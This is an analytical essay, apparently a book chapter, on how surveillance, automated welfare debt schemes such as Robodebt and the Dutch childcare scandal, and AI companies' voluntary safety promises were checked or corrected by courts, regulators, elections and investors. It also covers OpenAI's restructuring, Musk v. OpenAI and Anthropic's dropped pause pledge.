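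Immunity also removed most of the financial reason to refuse. A federal privacy law sets damages of at least $1,000 for each customer entitled to recover, so a judgment for ten million customers could have cost $10 billion. Congress granted immunity seven years after the conduct began, which set F, the size of the penalty in the earlier formula, to zero. A company that expects Congress to do this again risks less by complying with the next unlawful request.

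People who sued the government also struggled to establish standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show a real injury, but the NSA kept secret whom it watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, a surveillance power Congress had created in the same 2008 Act. They argued that they regularly spoke to the kinds of foreigners the NSA would target, and that some of them had started flying abroad to avoid talking by phone.

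The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in February 2013. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that an injury had to be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on five guesses, namely that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do so, get the secret court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch their own conversations. He added that they couldn't create an injury by paying for flights. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that the interception was about as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense.

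The majority also said its ruling left the law open to challenge, because prosecutors would have to notify any defendant against whom they used Section 702 evidence. The government's lawyer had assured the justices of this, but it emerged later that year that prosecutors had not been giving such notice.

### The leak, and the end of bulk collection

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records "on an ongoing daily basis" and forbade the company to tell anyone. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week. It had standing because it could now prove that the NSA was collecting its records.

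| Event | Date | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bush authorises the collection | October 2001 | – |
| USA Today reports that the NSA has a database of Americans' calls | May 2006 | 4 years 7 months |
| The Guardian publishes the Verizon order | June 2013 | 11 years 8 months |
| An appeals court rules the programme unlawful | May 2015 | 13 years 7 months |
| Bulk collection ends | November 2015 | 14 years 1 month |

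The press reported the basic story in 2006, but the government wouldn't confirm it, and the companies denied it or said nothing. Outsiders didn't have proof that would stand up in court until seven years later. Correction then took about two and a half years.

PCLOB had no members between 2008 and 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office only weeks before the leak. It then worked quickly, and in January 2014 three of its five members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. They reasoned that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that treating every call as relevant would make the relevance requirement meaningless. Section 215 also gave no power to demand new records every day, and it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

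The same PCLOB majority searched classified files for successes and did not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the US. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the legal reading was reasonable and noted that many judges had approved it. They also argued that counting foiled plots undervalued a tool that could help investigators quickly rule out a domestic connection. That argument has some merit, but seven years of court-approved use should have produced stronger examples.

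In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in the ACLU's case that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The court did not order the programme to stop, because Congress was about to vote. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, so supporters of surveillance needed a new law and reformers could bargain over its terms. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, signed on 2 June, the companies keep the records. The NSA must give the court a specific search term, such as a phone number, and may follow contacts for two steps instead of three.

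In 2018 the NSA deleted this smaller programme's records after companies had sent data the agency wasn't entitled to hold, and in early 2019 it ended this programme too. PCLOB later put the cost at about $100 million over four years. In that time, the programme only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

Customers of the immunised companies received no damages. No official was prosecuted for the programme, though the Justice Department charged Snowden with espionage.

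### How the companies behaved

AT&T was particularly cooperative. NSA staff wrote of its "extreme willingness to help" in a document that The New York Times and ProPublica published in 2015. No company that received a bulk order under Section 215 challenged it in court before the leak. After a judge publicly questioned the programme, Verizon challenged its order in January 2014 and lost.

Qwest, a smaller phone company, had refused from the start to take part, because the NSA wouldn't get a court order. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had withheld contracts in retaliation. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him, and he never proved it. But Qwest's refusal shows that the other companies had a choice, at least before the court orders began in 2006.

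Yahoo fought an order under a short-lived predecessor of Section 702. After Yahoo lost in the secret court in 2008, the government proposed a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week, reaching a total of about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo complied and lost its appeal. Unlike Anthropic, which publicly refused in 2026 to allow mass surveillance of Americans with its models, Yahoo could not tell its customers for five years that it had resisted. Because of this secrecy, customers could not reward companies for refusing or penalize them for agreeing.

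Once the public knew, the technology companies changed their practices fairly quickly. Google and Yahoo encrypted traffic between their data centres after reports that the NSA was tapping the links. In September 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that it could no longer unlock customers' phones. Verizon and AT&T began to publish transparency reports, which count government demands for data. The companies had commercial reasons to act. Germany's government announced in June 2014 that it would drop Verizon as a supplier, and one think tank had forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. That forecast dates from the first weeks after the leak, so it reflects early fears rather than actual losses.

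Apple's change came 15 months after the leak, while bulk collection ended after nearly 30 months, so by this comparison companies responded sooner. However, the companies that changed most were not the ones that had supplied the call records. Encrypting a phone hides its contents from Apple, but a phone company still has to know which number a customer is calling. A customer who left Verizon over the leak would probably have moved to another carrier that the government could serve with the same order.

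The companies had also complied for nearly twelve years before this pressure began, and the damages that might have deterred them no longer applied to those years. The phone companies were easy to regulate in the sense that they did what the government wanted, which was to hand over the records. The government should have enforced the law against them, but it had asked for the records and then protected the companies from the consequences.

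### Section 702 and its watchdog in 2026

Section 702 survived the reforms of 2015. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets and handling data. If the secret court approves the rules, the agencies can make companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. When Americans write to those foreigners, the agencies get their messages too, and the FBI can search those messages for an American by name without a warrant. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), FBI analysts have improperly searched for people connected with the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the racial justice protests of 2020. FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member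 surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

PCLOB now has one member, the Republican Beth Williams, because the Trump administration told its three Democrats to resign in January 2025. It needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused to resign, lost their posts and sued (Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). They won in May 2025 before Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA in 2009, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. In a 2026 case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court widened the president's power to remove officials. The appeals court heard the board members' case in November, and their lawyer argued that Congress had deliberately made the board independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked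 Firing By Trump*). Felten's term would have ended in January 2026 anyway, so a victory could no longer reinstate him.

In April 2026 the PCLOB's staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) under rules for operating without a quorum. They found that the programme was valuable and that its compliance had improved, and they worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called this a strong case for renewal, while an ACLU lawyer told Nextgov that nobody should take the report seriously. The staff may well be right about the programme's intelligence value. But readers could not compare a majority's reasoning with two dissents, as they could in 2014, because the board had only one member left, whom the president had chosen to keep.

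Congress was due to renew Section 702 by 20 April 2026. It passed short extensions instead, and the authority lapsed on 12 June after the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. Privacy concerns were part of the reason, but Democrats also refused to extend the law while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist with no known national security experience, was acting director of national intelligence.

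The surveillance continued because the secret court had approved another year of it in March, and existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits, and those that refuse risk fines of $250,000 a day, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill any gap. Surveillance under such an order would rest on the president's authority alone, as it did in October 2001.

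The March ruling is still secret. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the judges objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary, and by late October it had published neither. However, the Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, though he couldn't conclude that the bureau's problems were entirely in the past.

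The court's approval expires on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports renewal, says the only way to pass it in 2026 is to attach it to a larger bill. Reform groups object that this would deny Congress a separate vote on requiring warrants. Supporters have reason to hurry, since Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the new Democratic majority to reform the programme if the decision is left until that majority takes office.

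## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Unlike the people whose call records the NSA collected, who could not prove it was happening, benefit recipients in Australia and the Netherlands knew what their governments were doing to them, because the governments sent them bills. Both countries also have independent courts, free newspapers and official watchdogs. Each case still lasted for years, which suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle to correcting a government.

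### How Robodebt created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held earnings figures from employers for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's central step was to divide the longer figure evenly across the fortnights, which didn't require advanced AI. It then compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

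Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, and for the next 13 fortnights her only income is a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, she may earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. She earns nothing while claiming, so the A$6,500 she receives in total is correct.

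But her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year. The computer divides her $26,000 by 26 and treats the result, $1,000, as her income for every fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been $50 ($500 minus half of $900). The computer calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. If she doesn't reply, a 10% recovery fee raises the bill to $6,435.

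The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, described a very similar case in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). A woman identified as Ms H left her job in November 2010 and then claimed a benefit, but the tax data recorded her as working all year. She received a bill for $5,874.53, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The department later cut the debt to zero. It also cancelled a $3,777.43 debt owed by a casual security guard who couldn't get payslips because his employer had gone out of business.

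Officials had used averaging before, but rarely. They used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, and if the recipient's documents were inadequate, they wrote to the employer for payroll records. Their guidelines allowed averaging only when every other method had failed. For 2016–17 the department planned 783,000 reviews. To save labour, it stopped contacting employers and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes from six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years.

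The Australian government wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement.

### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began, according to the royal commission's history quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the second settlement. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for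 cabinet said no new legislation was needed and falsely stated that the way of calculating payments would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal.

The next warnings came from outside. By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed, though an appeal would have let a court settle the law for everyone. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, also warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that the government could not possibly have used it.

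The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 could have stopped the scheme, but it mostly recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. The Ombudsman noticed that the department had never estimated how many debts would be too high. He still accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, which meant only that the computer had calculated them correctly from that information. It later emerged that he did not go further partly because a senior official had intentionally misled his investigation.

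By the start of 2017, the press was heavily criticising the scheme. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which discouraged others from complaining. It called this an abuse of his power. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019, by then with Morrison as prime minister.

A test case filed in 2019 ended the scheme. On 27 November that year, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. The concession came more than four years after the scheme began and nearly three years after its faults became widely known.

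However, a court can rule only if somebody brings a case. Most individual debts were too small to justify the legal costs, and the people who owed them were often poor. Murphy thought the class action that followed could go ahead only because the law firm, Gordon Legal, agreed to charge nothing unless it won.

### The settlements and the royal commission

The government promised to refund the money it had collected, and in 2021 it settled the class action for a further $112 million, including legal costs. Murphy called the scheme's administration shameful but saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

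After the 2022 election brought the opposition to power, the new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. The commission reported in July 2023. It released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used these documents to seek to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was.

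In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million was for compensation. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. People who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without further proof or claim more for losses they can document. Compensation for psychiatric illness is limited to $50,000. If a false debt helped to cause someone's death, some of their relatives can also claim. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

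The inquiry and the lawsuits therefore depended on each other. After the first lawsuit, people could still call the affair an honest mistake. The royal commission had no power to award damages, and its documents helped victims get money only because they could return to court. Taxpayers fund these payments, which is one reason why they deter agencies less than they deter firms.

### What happened to the officials

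In a sealed section of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five public servants. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate because it thought the royal commission had already explored the evidence and it could not impose a sanction (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). It later reversed this decision and published its findings in March 2026.

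The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and it considered the remaining evidence too weak.

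The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC also cleared him of misleading cabinet. The royal commission had concluded that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so a finding of no corruption does not by itself refute that criticism.

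A separate public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The scheme took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), she called the lack of criminal charges grossly disappointing.

The government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned in November 2026 that the scandal could happen again. Its example, reported in Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, is a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the staff who assess them may not correct it. Parliament was still considering a bill that would make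 agencies tell people when an automated system has decided their case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they qualified. In 2013, after news reports of Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a crackdown. The authority treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the cost might have to repay the whole year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were missing. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

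Families came under suspicion in two main ways. Software gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. A fraud team also investigated childcare agencies and treated parents who used a suspect agency as suspects too. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families, many with a second nationality, who used the same agency in Eindhoven.

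The software was therefore only part of the problem. It helped officials choose whom to check, and it discriminated, but officials themselves applied the all-or-nothing rule that turned small errors into ruinous debts. With a fair risk score, the rule would have caused the same harm, spread more evenly.

In March 2017 one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Parliament didn't see her memo until 2020. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in August 2017, with little immediate effect. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking questions, though Omtzigt's party was in government. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what ministers had not disclosed. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report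 of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the cabinet, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law.

The Dutch data protection authority fined its own state for past violations, which Ohio could not do to the US Department of Energy. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk scores. In April 2022 it fined the agency another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters with some 270,000 names. The fines publicly established that the tax authority had broken the law, but they were tiny compared with the compensation bill, which ran to billions of euros. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 against a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution.

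Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline three years later, and by early 2025 officials had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on losses above €30,000, and the government planned to finish the process in 2027. Palmen, whose advice the authority had ignored in 2017, became the junior minister responsible for this work in December 2024.

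### Was the cabinet's resignation a penalty?

Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The Australian opposition politician Shorten (2021) thought this compared well with Australia, where Morrison had not sacked or demoted any minister over Robodebt.

The resignation did Rutte very little harm. An election was due in two months anyway, and he and most of his ministers stayed on as caretakers. His party came first in the election and gained a seat, and his new cabinet took office in January 2022. Eric Wiebes and Lodewijk Asscher lost more. Wiebes, who had earlier been responsible for the tax authority, left the government at once, and Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

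An election is a weak protection for a group as small as the scandal's victims, especially when other voters regard them as cheats. One could argue that democracy worked as it should, since voters knew about the scandal, weighed it against other issues, including the pandemic, and chose Rutte again. But few of them had received a false bill. The recognised victims were about 40,000 families in a country of more than 17 million people, and parents without Dutch citizenship, whom the software had marked as riskier, could not vote in national elections.

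The 2022 Australian election helped the victims more, because it gave control of the government's files to a party with a strong motive to publish them. An election can lead to disclosure this way only if the government loses. The Dutch committee exposed a government still in office, which is harder, and it needed a member of the governing coalition who was willing to embarrass his own side.

### People who could not go elsewhere

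Customers who receive false bills from a phone company can take their business elsewhere, but benefit recipients could not switch to another government. Leaving the benefit system would have meant giving up income that many of them needed to live on, and it would not have cancelled the debt, since Robodebt billed even people who had stopped claiming years earlier. The government could also take money from people's tax refunds and bank accounts, whereas a company usually needs a court order to collect a disputed bill this way.

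Even if recipients could have left, their departure would not have put pressure on the agency the way lost revenue does on a company, because a benefits office saves money when a claimant gives up. The government expected its 2015 package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the measure that began Robodebt, and every person who paid a false debt without arguing helped to meet that target.

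## AI companies' own promises under commercial pressure

The Australian and Dutch governments broke laws that outsiders could enforce, though slowly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made most of the promises in this case voluntarily, and each company later had commercial reasons to drop them.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors. OpenAI also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

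On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also expected to profit from a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the night of 21 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

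It is unclear whether profit overrode safety that week. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair blamed a breakdown of trust rather than a dispute over product safety. Still, the board's legal power had little effect once the staff and the main supplier opposed the board.

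### The attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would give up control and hold shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. A $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank soon followed, but it would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

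However, a charity can't simply hand its assets to investors. In American states the attorney general, the chief legal officer, makes sure charities use their assets for their stated purpose. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had authority over OpenAI because it was a Delaware corporation, and California's Rob Bonta did because OpenAI's headquarters and assets were in his state. Former employees, charities and academics urged both to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

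On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general accepted a revised restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The main terms were:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
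- The Foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see its safety information.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

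The attorneys general did not preserve the profit cap. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, but if OpenAI became as profitable as it hoped, the profits above the cap could have been worth far more. The Foundation does get extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's independence is also doubtful, because when the terms took effect, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company board they were supposed to supervise.

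OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control just over four months after announcing it, much sooner than Australia gave up Robodebt. One reason is that OpenAI couldn't safely complete its restructuring until the attorneys general were satisfied, and it stood to lose $20 billion if they took too long. The Australian government, by contrast, kept collecting money while people argued about the law.

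### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in February 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity". He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring undone. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit, that he had once pushed for a for-profit company himself, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

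On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, as Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. California allows three years to sue over misuse of charitable assets and two over unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk testified that he had trusted Altman's reassurances until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, but the jury decided that he had known enough to sue by 2021.

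The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. Even a timely claim might have failed. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, meaning the two attorneys general.

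Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did more for monitoring by making public hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes, along with Brockman's diaries. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors defended the for-profit arm at trial, testifying that it had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. Few people could have taken a case this far. Musk could afford to, and he had donated to OpenAI, unlike most people affected by its products.

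### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which gives their directors more freedom than those of an ordinary company to put the public ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered the public's interest as well.

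According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute that imposes this duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion in the next three months, but the safety team wants those months for more tests. The directors could justify waiting as a way to protect the public, or justify releasing the model on the grounds that it will help customers and that a competitor would have released one anyway. A court should accept either decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

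Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. At that price, 2% would have been worth $22 billion, but listing cut the threshold to about 24,000 shares. A wealthy safety charity could buy that many, although to sue on the company's behalf it would generally need to have owned them when the directors made the disputed decision. Most large shareholders are more likely to complain that a company gave up too much profit than too little.

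Customers and the public can't bring such a suit because, under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public purpose. They can still sue over a broken contract or a harmful product. Lawmakers wanted directors to be able to consider the public without being sued by everyone whose interests they considered, a risk to which a company that names humanity as its beneficiary could be especially exposed. But the public must then rely on investors to enforce the directors' duty to weigh its interests. Directors must report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders.

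On paper, OpenAI's directors now face a stricter rule on safety than Anthropic's, because they may not consider returns when deciding safety questions, while Anthropic's directors may weigh the two. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it had once been a charity, which Anthropic never was.

### Anthropic's trust and its dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have no financial interest in the company and bring expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. A special share lets the trust elect a majority of the board, now four of seven directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects can.

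The seven co-founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about the votes, the trust is weakest in the situation OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive.

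The trust did not prevent Anthropic from giving up its best-known safety promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but it makes no such promise if a competitor is level or ahead.

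Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities had proved less clear than it had hoped, governments had not passed the rules it expected, and a company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to disclose more, including regular risk reports, some of which outside experts would review.

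Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, replied that the change was further evidence that society is unprepared for the risks. He welcomed the emphasis on openness, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another problem is that every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and if each will stop only when the others do, none will stop first. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025, allowing itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

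Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. But it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and people had relied on that promise as evidence that the company would accept a large loss for safety. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, at great commercial risk, in the same week that it dropped the pledge, and both it and OpenAI paused some training later that year.

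Anthropic's public statements about slowing down now differ. On the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz interprets the IPO filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The filing is probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do, since buyers of the shares can sue over false statements in it.

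### Google and weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of the work in early 2018, and the press reported it in March. Thousands signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later it published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

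The employees succeeded within three months of the first press reports, faster than anyone in the government cases and without a court or regulator. Google needed skilled AI researchers, who could easily find other jobs, while the contract was reportedly worth only $9 million at first, less than 0.01% of its parent company's 2017 revenue of about $111 billion. Google's withdrawal did not change what the Pentagon did with drone footage, because other contractors took over the work.

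Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. They promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google cited competition as its reason without identifying a mistake in the old principle, though one can reasonably think that a democracy's army should have good AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million.

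Employees objected again, but they had less influence by then. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The market for defence AI had grown, and any researchers who left over the weapons pledge would have found several of Google's competitors selling to the Pentagon too.

| Promise | Made | What happened to it | Outsiders who could enforce it |
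|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | March 2019 | Survived a plan to end it | Two attorneys general |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits | March 2019 | Ended after 6 years 7 months | Two attorneys general, who accepted the change |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Ended after 6 years 8 months | None |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Ended after 2 years 5 months | None |

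Google and Anthropic faced no fine for dropping their promises. A regulator might have been able to act if either company had secretly broken its promise while claiming to keep it, but both withdrew openly. The only remaining pressure to keep the promises was the anger of employees and customers, which had to outweigh the commercial disadvantage of keeping them, and that disadvantage grew with competition. Only one of the four promises survived, and the company needed someone else's permission to break it, though four promises are too few to establish a rule.

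### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company and some shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest public offering on record. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing but has postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which relays a Financial Times report.

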